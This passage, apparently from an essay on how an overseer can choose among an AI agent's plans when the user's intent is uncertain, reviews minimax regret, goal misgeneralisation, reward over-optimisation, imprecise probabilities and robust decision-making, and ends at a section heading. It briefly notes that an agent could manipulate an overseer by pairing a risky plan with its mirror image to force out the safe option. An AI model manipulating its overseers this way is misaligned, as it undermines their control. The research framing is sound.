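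The comparison with worst-case training is also slightly uneven because that method used a fixed δ throughout, which may account for some of the gap between 0.79 and 1.43. Spreading the bonus can't explain the whole gap, because the hard version also beat worst-case training comfortably.

A bigger limitation is that the "true" reward was itself a model. Wang and colleagues used this gold model to label the 20,000 pairs of responses that trained the proxy, to tune the methods' settings, and to identify when each run peaked. An overseer without such an evaluator couldn't tune δ this way or know when to stop training. We also don't know whether people would prefer the responses that the gold model scored higher.

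The advantage of regret training depended on the quality of the proxy. The methods performed similarly with a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model 95.2% of the time, but differed more with a cruder one that agreed 73.6% of the time. Over-optimisation was also worse with the cruder proxy. The experiment measured performance under only one version of the truth. It did not search the candidate set for the reward under which each trained model does worst, so it provides no direct evidence about the guarantees.

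### Situations that were rare in training

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is accurate. Suppose a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner will do almost as well in training as one that learns to find cheese. In a maze where the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse will still run efficiently to the corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

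In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study whether the training objective can prevent this. They call each maze a *level*, and they call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. The candidates in this study are therefore environments, and the agent can see which one it is in.

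Their first theorem concerns training that maximises the average return. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere counts as successfully trained, because such a policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

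The loss after deployment can be much larger. Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, ε is 0.02, and the corner-seeking policy loses more than 0.8 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is at most 0.01, which is below ε. If 90% of the levels after deployment are distinguishing, its average loss is more than 0.72. The theorem shows that average-case training permits this policy, though a learning algorithm might still find a better one.

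The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Any policy whose largest expected regret is within ε of the minimum gets within ε of the best possible return, whatever mixture of these levels it meets later:

1. The policy can see the level, so it could in principle act optimally in every one. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.
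3. Its average regret over any mixture of levels is then also at most ε.

The corner-seeking policy has a regret of more than 0.8 in some levels, so regret training with an ε of 0.02 rules it out.

The first step does not apply when the overseer is unsure what the user wants. The agent in the file example can't see whether the user meant A, B or C, and no plan has zero regret under all three. Archive's bound of 30 is the lowest available without randomising, and accurate training can't reduce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a version of the theorem for levels that the policy can't fully observe, and its bound includes this unavoidable regret.

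The experiments used three small grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. The average-case method, *domain randomisation*, draws levels from a fixed distribution. The regret methods estimate the policy's regret on each level they draw, keep the levels with the highest estimates, and train on those. One regret method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps.

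In the cheese-in-the-corner world, average-case training with domain randomisation produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret methods learned to find the cheese when only 1% of the mazes did, and some learned at lower shares. When a graph algorithm supplied the exact best score for each level, ACCEL generalised well in all three worlds, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000. The regret methods had a smaller advantage in the world where the proxy goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, because average-case training also worked there once about 1% of levels were distinguishing.

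These methods find a dangerous level only if they come across it. When training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The methods also require the best policy's score on each level. Nobody has a graph algorithm that computes this score outside a toy world, so the practical version uses the highest score the agent has achieved on the level.

With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary domain randomisation in the third environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so gathering every key was sensible, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent rarely got a high score by luck, so its best score so far was too low and its regret looked small on the levels it most needed to practise.

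Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that worst-case *value* training can also produce goal misgeneralisation if even the best policy does poorly in some situations. Suppose walls surround the cheese in one maze. Every policy scores zero there, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero, and the training doesn't favour a mouse that finds cheese in the other mazes. Every policy's *regret* in the blocked maze is also zero, so a regret-maximising adversary instead picks a maze where the mouse could have done better.

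The results depend on the reward being correct in the rare levels. Suppose a faulty sensor rewards the mouse for sitting still in one unusual maze. The mouse's regret there looks high, so a regret method will repeatedly train the mouse on that maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in such cases and leave the problem to future work. Their method protects against unfamiliar situations when the intention is clear, whereas Wang and colleagues' method protects against an unclear intention on familiar prompts. An agent given vague instructions in an unfamiliar folder has both problems.

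### A prior that may be badly wrong

Worst-case rules should be most useful when there is a risk of a rare disaster. Neither study includes such a risk, but *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does. Its agent follows *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which hypotheses can leave some probabilities unspecified, and chooses actions by Γ-maximin. The paper compares this agent with ordinary Bayesian agents on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms.

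In one bandit problem, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change at every step, perhaps because of an adversary, so past results don't help predict future ones. The worst-case agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better always pulls the first, and may average only 0.3.

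This comparison favours the worst-case agent, because the Bayesian agents had priors that put all their weight on one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues say that an agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm. A minimax-regret agent would do the same if it had to choose a single arm, since the largest possible regret is 0.5 per pull for the first arm and 0.3 for the second.

Their trap problem is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm is a trap that occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a definite probability that the world is risky, while the worst-case agent doesn't assign one. Regret here is the expected shortfall compared with someone who knows everything about the world.

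| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Median regret, worst-case agent | Median regret, Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

If the prior is right and most worlds are risky, the Bayesian and worst-case agents behave almost identically. If the prior is badly wrong, the Bayesian agent's regret is more than 60 times the worst-case agent's, and it suffers the large loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the worst-case agent. Another Bayesian agent, which explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs, does hardly any better, with a median regret of 595.2. But when nearly all worlds are safe and the prior reflects this, the worst-case agent has about 100 times as much regret as the Bayesian one.

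The numbers make sense if each run has 100 pulls and the trap goes off on 1% of the pulls of the trapped arm. That arm then returns 9.6 less per pull on average than the other, because 0.3 − (0.7 − 10) = 9.6. The worst-case agent typically tries the trapped arm once and then avoids it. The misinformed Bayesian agent typically pulls it about 64 times, because it can learn that the world is risky only from the disaster itself. In a safe world, the worst-case agent pulls the worse arm about 99 times out of 100, losing 0.4 each time.

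On these figures, the Bayesian agent could have avoided the trap without an accurate prior. Once an agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, the two arms have equal expected value when the chance of a risky world is 4%, because 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. An agent with a 10% prior would be about as cautious as the worst-case agent, and would also lose about as much in safe worlds. The large gap in the table comes from a prior of 1%, which is low enough to make the trap look attractive.

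An overseer who can justify even a rough lower bound on the chance of disaster may therefore not need the worst-case rule in a case like this. The rule is more useful when nobody can say whether the chance is 1% or 10%, and the possible loss is large enough for the difference to matter.

Aryal and colleagues measure regret, but they don't test an agent that tries to minimise its worst-case regret. On a single pull, the safer arm has a regret of at most 0.4 and the riskier arm up to 9.6, so such an agent would also choose the safer arm if it couldn't randomise. The trap problem therefore shows how a worst-case agent differs from one that trusts its prior, but not whether worst-case value or worst-case regret gives better protection.

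### A world that changes

The two rules do come apart in an investment problem from Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*. An investor repeatedly decides how much of an asset to hold. Its returns vary at random around an unknown average, the *drift*. An investor who knew that the drift was x would hold

x / (λσ²),

where λ measures dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the returns. The candidate set is a range of possible drifts.

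Under the worst-case rule, the investor acts as if the drift were the value in this range closest to zero. If the range is 2% to 5%, the investor holds the amount that would be right for 2%. If the range is −1% to 5%, the investor never buys anything, because holding nothing gives a utility of zero whatever the drift is, while any other position has a negative expected utility under some drift in the range. The investor still buys nothing even when almost sure that the drift is positive, or when years of good returns support that belief.

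Minimax regret avoids this paralysis. Mueller and colleagues measure regret as the total shortfall compared with an investor who knows the drift. A policy that stays too cautious falls further behind at every step, so a policy must learn from the returns to keep its regret low over a long period. They prove that as the period gets longer, any nearly optimal policy spends almost all its time close to the right position for the true drift.

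This specialisation becomes a weakness if the drift changes. Mueller and colleagues simulated an asset whose drift was positive for a long time and then turned negative. The minimax-regret policy had built up a large position and failed to adapt. An investor following the worst-case rule would have held nothing, missing the gains but avoiding the losses.

At least part of the blame lies with the candidate set rather than the regret rule. Every candidate had a constant drift, so the set did not include the true course of events, and the coverage assumption failed. An average-case policy trained on constant drifts was slow to respond for the same reason. Another average-case policy, trained on drifts that changed over time, cut its position much faster and did considerably better overall. Mueller and colleagues did not train a minimax-regret policy on changing drifts, so we don't know how much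 of the problem a better candidate set would solve.

They tested the effect of the training set more thoroughly in *hedging*, which means trading a stock to offset the risk of a contract based on its price. The stock's volatility was unknown. They trained one neural network on simulations with constant volatility, and another on simulations where it had a 1% chance of changing each day. They trained both networks to minimise a measure of loss that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so neither followed the worst-case or the regret rule.

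The two networks scored almost the same in ordinary tests. With constant volatility, the network trained on constant volatility had a risk score of 10.31 and the other had 10.33 (lower is better). With occasional changes in volatility, the scores were 10.19 and 10.15. But when Mueller and colleagues forced the volatility to change just before trading began, the gap grew to as much as 1.48 points, with 16.42 for the constant-volatility network and 14.94 for the other. Large changes were too rare in the ordinary tests to affect the average much. An overseer who compares agents only by their average score in simulation could easily miss this weakness.

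The pattern also appeared in real data. On share prices of large American companies from 2016 to 2025, the network trained on changing volatility had the lowest risk for six of ten types of contract. The other network did slightly better on the other four. In all of these problems, the agent's trades don't affect prices, so it can't learn faster by experimenting or change what it is trying to predict.

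### How much caution costs

Across these studies, how much an agent loses through worst-case training depends mainly on how much the cautious option earns. The investor who holds nothing gives up every possible gain, and the bandit agent in a safe world gives up more than half of what it could earn. Worst-case training can also do better than the less cautious alternative, as it did in two of Liu and colleagues' five environments, so an overseer should first ask how badly the less cautious agent could do.

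Regret training was less conservative than worst-case training wherever the two gave different answers, but it needed more information. To calculate regret, a trainer has to know the best achievable result under each candidate. The keys-and-chests agent failed because its estimate of that benchmark was too low. The investor failed because its benchmark assumed a constant drift. Worst-case value doesn't require a benchmark, so it is easier to calculate when nobody knows the best achievable result.

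The evidence that regret is the better compromise comes from problems where mistakes do little harm. Only Wang and colleagues train models under all three kinds of rule, and in their experiment a bad response just gets a low score. Aryal and colleagues include a disaster, but no regret-minimising agent. None of the four studies therefore tests whether regret training still looks better when one mistake can do permanent damage. The earlier examples suggest that it might not, since a regret bound does not guarantee a minimum level of performance, and Ho's controller with the better regret guarantee had no limit on its peak.

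None of these experiments tests the clean-up problem either, in which a person means one of several definite things and the agent doesn't know which. The true objective is a gold reward model, a piece of cheese, a slot machine's payout or an investor's utility, and nobody asked a person afterwards whether the agent had done what they wanted. The systems are also small, with at most half a billion parameters, and none of them carries out long tasks with tools such as a deletion command.

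A more direct test would start with real requests whose writers have privately recorded what they meant. Researchers could build one candidate set for each request, train or select agents under each rule, and include some actions that can't be undone. They could then report each agent's lowest value, largest regret and average, separating requests where the set contained the true intention from those where it didn't.

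## Averaging over the candidates, or keeping every plan that could be best

An overseer who can say how likely each intention is can take the Bayesian approach and average over them. The overseer puts one probability distribution, the *prior*, over the candidate intentions, revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and approves the plan with the highest expected value. In the file example, equal weights on A, B and C give expected values of 20 for Delete, 45 for Archive and about 13 for List, so the overseer approves Archive.

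Averaging avoids two problems with the earlier rules. An unrelated event can change which plan maximin selects, and adding a plan that nobody would approve can change which plan minimax regret selects. A plan's expected value depends only on its own row, so adding the reckless plan that wipes the disk partition leaves Archive at 45 and Delete at 20. If there is an even chance that a colleague will deal with the folder first, the gaps between the plans halve, but their order doesn't change. Averaging over a prior also ranks every pair of plans, so the overseer always gets an answer.

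Suppose the user has just complained about a full disk, and the overseer's weights are 0.8 for A and 0.1 each for B and C. Delete has an expected value of 76 and Archive 62.5, so the overseer approves Delete, even though it is worth −40 if the user only wanted a list. A Bayesian would defend this because a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 points lowers Delete's expected value by 4 points, while its advantage over Archive under A is worth 24. The overseer would approve Archive instead if Delete were worth less than −175 under C.

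But with the same weights, the reckless plan has an expected value of 105, so the overseer would approve wiping the partition even though doing so is worth −50 under B and −100 under C. Averaging protects the user from a bad outcome only as far as that outcome's weight and value lower the average.

### Where the weights come from

The usual objection to averaging is that the prior is arbitrary. An overseer may have good reason to think A is likely but no reason to choose 0.7 over 0.6, and the decision can depend on which number they use. If B and C share the remaining probability equally, averaging favours Delete over Archive once A's probability exceeds 7/11 (about 0.64).

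Giving every possibility the same weight doesn't solve this because, as we saw, splitting A into two versions changes the result. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* describes a similar problem for continuous quantities. Suppose the overseer knows only that the user values free space between one and four times as much as a usable archive. If every ratio in this range is equally likely, the chance that it is below two is one third. But the overseer could equally well use the value of an archive relative to free space, which lies between a quarter and one. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, the chance that the original ratio is below two is two thirds.

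Bayesians reply that every rule gives the candidates some weight, and that a prior at least makes the weights visible. List, for example, has the highest expected value only if C has a probability of at least 10/13 (about 0.77). An overseer who follows maximin and approves List therefore acts like someone who is fairly sure the user wanted a list.

A theorem by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, supports this reply. It applies to credal sets that include their own boundary, such as all probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8 inclusive. If a plan is not best in expectation under any distribution in such a set, then some random mixture of plans that are each best under at least one of the distributions has a higher expected value than that plan under every distribution in the set. An overseer who can randomise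 therefore gives up expected value by choosing such a plan, whichever distribution in the set is right.

This doesn't show that the overseer should start from one prior, because approving List fits every prior that gives C more than 0.8. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes two reasons for stating a range. Someone may be committed to a definite probability but unable to work out what it is. Someone else may know exactly what they believe and find that the evidence gives no reason to rule out any number between 0.4 and 0.8. Levi thinks the second person can choose a plan that is best under one of these distributions without claiming that this distribution is correct.

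### Rules that can keep several plans

If the overseer has a credal set Γ, several plans may reasonably be considered best. Three rules determine which of them to keep. E_P(π) denotes the expected value of plan π under distribution P.

- **E-admissibility** keeps π if there is a P in Γ such that E_P(π) ≥ E_P(π′) for every rival π′.
- **Maximality** keeps π if, for every rival π′, there is a P in Γ such that E_P(π) ≥ E_P(π′).
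- **Interval dominance** keeps π if, for every rival π′, the highest expected value of π over Γ is at least as high as the lowest expected value of π′ over Γ.

Troffaes applies all three after removing any plan that a rival equals or beats under every candidate and strictly beats under at least one.

The definitions of E-admissibility and maximality differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, explain the difference by imagining the credal set as a committee of experts, each with their own distribution. A plan is E-admissible if a single expert thinks it is at least as good as every rival. It is maximal if, for each rival, some expert thinks the plan is at least as good, but the expert can differ from rival to rival.

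Every E-admissible plan is maximal, because the expert who ranks it top rates it at least as high as every rival. Every maximal plan also survives interval dominance, because if some expert rates π at least as high as π′, then π's highest expected value can't be below π′'s lowest. The plan that Γ-maximin selects is always maximal, since a rival that every expert rated higher would have a higher minimum expected value. However, the selected plan may not be E-admissible.

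These rules all give different answers in Troffaes's coin example, which we used for Γ-maximin. The probability of heads is again between 0.28 and 0.7, and the table shows all six gambles.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
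| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

- Γ-maximin keeps only gamble 5, which has the highest minimum.
- Interval dominance keeps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. It removes gamble 4, whose highest expected value of 2.30 is below the 2.35 that gamble 5 guarantees.
- Maximality keeps 1, 2, 3 and 5. It also removes gamble 6, because gamble 1 has a higher expected value whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75, which covers the whole range. Interval dominance misses this because it compares gamble 6 at its best with gamble 1 at its worst, although both do best when heads is likely.
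- E-admissibility keeps 1, 2 and 3. Gamble 2 is best if the probability of heads is below 0.4, gamble 3 from there to two thirds, and gamble 1 above that. Gamble 5 is never best, as we saw earlier.

In the file example, A's probability again lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and B and C share the rest equally. List's expected value is at most 13 and Archive's is at least 47.5, so all three rules remove List. Delete and Archive both stay, because Archive is best when A's probability is below 0.64 and Delete is best when it is higher.

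The rules also differ in how much computation they need. With n plans, interval dominance requires the highest and lowest expected value of each, or 2n calculations. Maximality requires a calculation for every ordered pair of plans, or n² − n. For 1,000 plans, that is 2,000 calculations against 999,000. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance first, to remove the clearly inferior plans, and then applying a stricter rule to the rest. This is safe because interval dominance never removes a plan that the stricter rules would keep.

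### A plan that is never the best

Levi and Peter Walley disagree about options like Gamble 5. Walley accepts any maximal option, whereas Levi accepts an option only if it is best under at least one distribution that the person has not ruled out.

In Levi's example, a person can do nothing or take one of two gambles on an event of unknown probability. The first gamble pays $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't. The second pays $55 if the event doesn't happen and loses $45 if it does. For each gamble, there is some distribution under which doing nothing is better, so doing nothing is maximal. But the gambles' expected values always add up to $10, so at least one of them is better than doing nothing under every distribution.

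Now suppose the gambles pay $45 and lose $55. Doing nothing is then the best option whenever the event's probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. Levi thinks a good rule should distinguish this case from the first. E-admissibility does, since it accepts doing nothing only in the second case. Maximality accepts all three options in both cases, because it compares them two at a time, and in each pair neither option is better under every candidate probability.

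The mixture theorem also gives a reason to reject the maximal options that Levi rejects. A 20% chance of gamble 2 and an 80% chance of gamble 3 is worth exactly 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, more than gamble 5's 2.35. If people can choose any such mixture, gamble 5 is no longer maximal and the disagreement disappears. According to Levi, Walley thinks it reasonable to assume that they can. Levi replies that people can do this only in exceptional cases, and that if they always could, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options.

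In the file example, suppose B has been ruled out and archiving frees so little space that it is worth only 30 under A. Delete is then worth 100 under A and −40 under C, Archive 30 and 5, and List 10 and 20. Archive has a higher expected value than Delete only if A's probability is below about 0.39, and a higher one than List only if it is above about 0.43. No probability meets both conditions, so Archive is never best, but it is still maximal because neither Delete nor List is better under both A and C. The agent could instead delete the files 24% of the time and list them otherwise. It would then do better than Archive under both candidates, with expected values of 31.6 under A and 5.6 under C.

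Few overseers would be comfortable rejecting Archive because of a lottery that destroys the files about one time in four. Levi's side can reasonably reply that such an overseer must think losing the files is worse than −40. If Delete is worth −60 under C, Archive becomes the best plan when A's probability is between about 0.43 and 0.48, and E-admissibility keeps it. The disagreement therefore matters most when the values are rough. E-admissibility makes full use of the numbers, so a modest error in one can remove a sensible compromise. Maximality is less sensitive to such errors but keeps more plans. I would use maximality unless I trusted the values to within a few points.

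Jansen and colleagues offer a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. As in maximality, different experts can defend a plan against different rivals, but the experts' distributions must lie within a chosen distance ε of each other. The rule is the same as E-admissibility when ε is zero, and the same as maximality when ε is large enough. In the last example, experts who disagree about A by less than 4 percentage points can defend Archive, so the rule keeps it even when ε is small.

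### Choosing among the survivors

An overseer who has to act still needs some way to choose between Delete and Archive. The overseer has no preference because the comparison is unresolved, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from having no preference because two options are equally good. A small improvement to either option would break a tie, but adding one point to every value in Delete's row would not settle this choice, since Archive would still be better if A's probability were 0.5.

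Levi suggests a second rule for choosing among the E-admissible options, such as taking the one with the highest minimum expected value. In the file example, this rule picks Archive, whose minimum is 47.5, over Delete, whose minimum is 28. In the coin example, it picks gamble 3, because gamble 5 is not E-admissible. Walley allows the same second rule but applies it to the maximal options, so it picks gamble 5, as ordinary Γ-maximin does.

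Under Levi's two-stage method, adding a second risky option can rule out the safe one, an awkward consequence that Levi accepts. In the example with the $55 gambles, suppose the person knows nothing about the event's probability. Offered only one gamble, they do nothing, because the gamble could lose $45. If the mirror-image gamble is also available, doing nothing is no longer E-admissible, and they must take one of the gambles. An agent could exploit this by proposing a risky plan together with its mirror image, forcing the overseer to reject the safe alternative.

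Another approach is to compare how much of the credal set favours each plan. Jansen and colleagues measure the distance between the two most different distributions under which a plan is best, and the size of the largest regular region that fits among those distributions. In our example, this favours Archive, which is best over a range of about 0.24 in A's probability, compared with about 0.16 for Delete. However, comparing widths is close to treating every probability in the range as equally likely, which brings back the problem with equal weights. The result also depends on where the range ends. If the upper limit were 0.95 instead of 0.8, Delete would have the wider range.

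None of these rules limits how bad a surviving plan can be. Delete survives although it is worth −40 under C. If we add the reckless plan, E-admissibility keeps it too, because it is best whenever A's probability is above about 0.57. Delete is then never best, so E-admissibility rejects it. Under minimax regret, adding a plan can bring back one that was already rejected. This can't happen under E-admissibility, but a new plan can still eliminate a less harmful one.

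The problem is worse when we have only a set of candidates without probabilities, because we keep any plan that is best under at least one candidate, however badly it does under the others. All three original plans would stay. If we added the reckless plan, it would stay too, and would again eliminate Delete. Applying a floor of 5 before comparing the plans removes both Delete and the reckless plan, so neither can affect the choice between Archive and List.

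### Elga's argument for a single prior

Some philosophers think that the trouble with these rules shows that credal sets are a mistake. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. The argument uses two bets on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

- The bet *against* H loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
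- The bet *on* H wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

A person is offered the bet against H and, immediately after deciding whether to take it, the bet on H. They know in advance that both bets will be offered, care only about money, value each dollar equally, and don't change their mind about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5.

A person with a precise probability never refuses both. The bet against H is worth taking if the probability of H is below 0.6, and the bet on H is worth taking if it is above 0.4. Every number meets at least one of these conditions. Elga then argues as follows for someone whose probability for H is the range from 0.1 to 0.8:

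1. If such a person can be perfectly rational, some acceptable rule must say how the range limits what they may do.
2. An acceptable rule must forbid refusing both bets, because taking both is certain to be better.
3. Permissive rules such as E-admissibility fail this test. Each bet is better than nothing under some probabilities in the range and worse under others, so the person may refuse each one.
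4. Strict rules pass but defeat the purpose of having a range. For example, a rule that uses the midpoint values a ticket paying $100 if H is true at exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is also too vague to support this price.
5. Rules that tie the second decision to the first also fail. One version narrows the person's range to 0.6–0.8 when they refuse the bet against H, but refusing a bet is not evidence about rain. Other versions require the person to follow a plan, or forbid the sequence of two refusals. They then forbid refusing the bet on H after the other bet, but allow it when the bet on H comes alone, although the person faces the same possible gains and losses.
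6. No acceptable rule is left, so a perfectly rational person has precise probabilities.

The most direct reply is that Elga overlooked a rule, Γ-maximin. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he concedes that it escapes his argument if the person thinks ahead. If they take the bet against H, adding the bet on H guarantees $5 in total, while stopping there could have an expected value as low as −$5, so they will add it. If they refuse the bet against H, the bet on H alone could have an expected value as low as −$7.50, so they will refuse it. At the start they are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, and they take both bets.

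Chandler proves that this works for any range, provided that the person is certain to choose rationally later, remember what they did and keep the same range. Under the same conditions, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still allow the person to refuse both bets. Mahtani (2016) explains in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that a permissive rule doesn't determine what the person will do about the bet on H, so they can't take that decision into account when considering the bet against H. Mahtani also argues that anyone with imprecise probabilities will bet unpredictably, which would undermine the defence of Γ-maximin as well. Elga points out another drawback of Γ-maximin, which is that it sometimes makes people pay to *avoid* relevant information.

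Others reject the second premise. Levi holds that nobody is obliged to use the same distribution for both decisions, and Bradley and Steele defend rules that permit two refusals without requiring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that credal sets could still be the right way to describe beliefs even if no good decision rule existed. An argument like Elga's would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that Elga's argument fails if we understand imprecise probabilities as a kind of vagueness.

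An overseer can face a version of Elga's problem. Suppose an agent asks to copy the project into an archive folder, which is worth 15 if the user wants an archive and −10 if they want space. It then asks to delete the originals, which is worth 15 if they want space and −10 if they want an archive. If the two values can be added, doing both is worth 5 either way, but an overseer who applies E-admissibility to each step separately could refuse both. Reviewing the two steps as one plan avoids this, because all the rules in this section then rule out refusing both.

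Even if Elga is right, the overseer still has to choose a prior. Elga says that the same evidence may permit several probability functions, as long as each is precise. One overseer could therefore give A a probability of 0.5 and approve Archive, while another with the same evidence gives it 0.7 and approves Delete.

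## Plans that are good enough under most candidates

An overseer who distrusts every prior can fall back on the worst-case rule, but then one far-fetched candidate may determine the choice. People who plan water supplies or climate policy have the same difficulty, because they must act now for conditions decades away. Many of them look for a plan that does acceptably well in most of the futures they can imagine, instead of trying to find the best one.

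### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND developed *Robust Decision Making* (RDM) for this purpose around the turn of the millennium. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems like climate change. RDM uses computer models to stress-test plans instead of forecasting what will happen. The steps carry over to candidate intentions fairly directly:

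1. **Propose plans.** Analysts usually start with plans already under discussion, and an overseer could start with Delete, Archive and List.
2. **Run every plan in many scenarios.** A scenario fixes a value for everything the analysts are unsure about. For the overseer, each candidate intention is a scenario. A fuller set would also vary details such as how much space the user needs.
3. **Find the conditions in which each plan fails.** Analysts set a standard, mark the runs that miss it, and use a statistical program to find a short description of those runs. With a standard of 10, Archive fails only if the user just wanted a list.
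4. **Revise the plans.** The agent could archive the files and leave a list of them in the old folder. Suppose this is worth 70, 60 and 15 under A, B and C. It then meets the standard under all three.
5. **Compare the trade-offs.** The revised plan is 60 points better than List under A and 50 better under B, but 5 points worse under C. RDM leaves people to decide whether they accept this.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study by Robalino and Lempert that compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two across 1,611 plausible futures. Analysts repeat the method's steps as often as they need to, and the last step is to search the wider range of possibilities for counterexamples to the recommendation. An overseer could do the same by looking for a reading of the request under which the favoured plan goes badly.

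RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes an application in Southern California, where the Inland Empire Utilities Agency planned to increase its groundwater use by 75% and its use of recycled water more than sixfold by 2025. The researchers simulated this plan up to 2040 in 200 scenarios, all with declining rainfall. They counted a run as a failure if supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion in total, a limit within 20% of what the agency expected to pay.

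The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 scenarios. It was likely to fail when rainfall fell sharply, climate change greatly reduced imported water, and less water seeped into the groundwater basin, all at the same time. The researchers then tested eight revised plans. One kept the original plan but added measures, such as capturing storm water, whenever the agency's five-year average reserve fell below a threshold. It failed in only about 30 scenarios. Taking all the extra measures at the start eliminated almost all the failures.

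The researchers left out every scenario in which rainfall stayed the same or rose, so the 120 failures don't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The agency was also fortunate, since it expected many local measures to cost less than imported water. Acting early therefore reduced both its risk and its costs, although it could still use up staff time and political goodwill. The updating plan worked because the agency could measure its reserves, but an agent has no comparable way to measure what a user meant.

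Making a plan robust usually means giving something up. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three ways of generating plans for an imaginary town that releases pollution into a lake. Too much pollution changes the lake permanently. The first method searches for good plans in a single reference scenario, then tests them in others. The second repeats the search in scenarios where the first plans failed. The third searches directly for plans that do well across a set of scenarios.

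The more the search took account of robustness, the more robust the final plans were, and the worse they did in the reference scenarios. Letting the town adjust its policy over time made the plans more robust but didn't reduce this loss of performance. Bartholomew and Kwakkel consider the second method a practical compromise. An overseer using it would ask the agent for plans based on several readings of the request, instead of testing only plans designed for the most obvious one.

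### Counting the candidates that a plan satisfies

The rule that usually goes with RDM is *robust satisficing*. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, define it as deciding what outcome is good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. For a standard s, let

S(π) = {θ in Θ : v(π, θ) ≥ s}

be the set of candidates under which plan π is good enough. The rule picks the plan for which this set is largest. With a short list of candidates, we can simply count them.

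| Standard | Delete | Archive | List | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Archive or List |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | List |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Archive |
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Delete or Archive |
| 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Delete |

Changing only the standard can make any of the three plans win. At a standard of 10, the highest that any plan can meet under every candidate, the rule picks the same plan as maximin. At a standard of 80, it picks the plan that could destroy the user's files, because no other plan can reach 80 under any candidate. An overseer therefore has to justify the standard with something outside the table, such as what result the user could accept.

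The rule also counts every failure equally, whatever its size. With a standard of 50, Archive's 5 under C is one failure, and so is Delete's −40. A loss of 40,000 would also be one failure. No plan reaches 50 under C, so C doesn't affect the choice. To protect against disaster, the overseer has to set the standard at the point where disaster begins. A standard of 0 would do this in the file example, and only Archive and List meet it under all three candidates.

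### Whether counting assumes a prior

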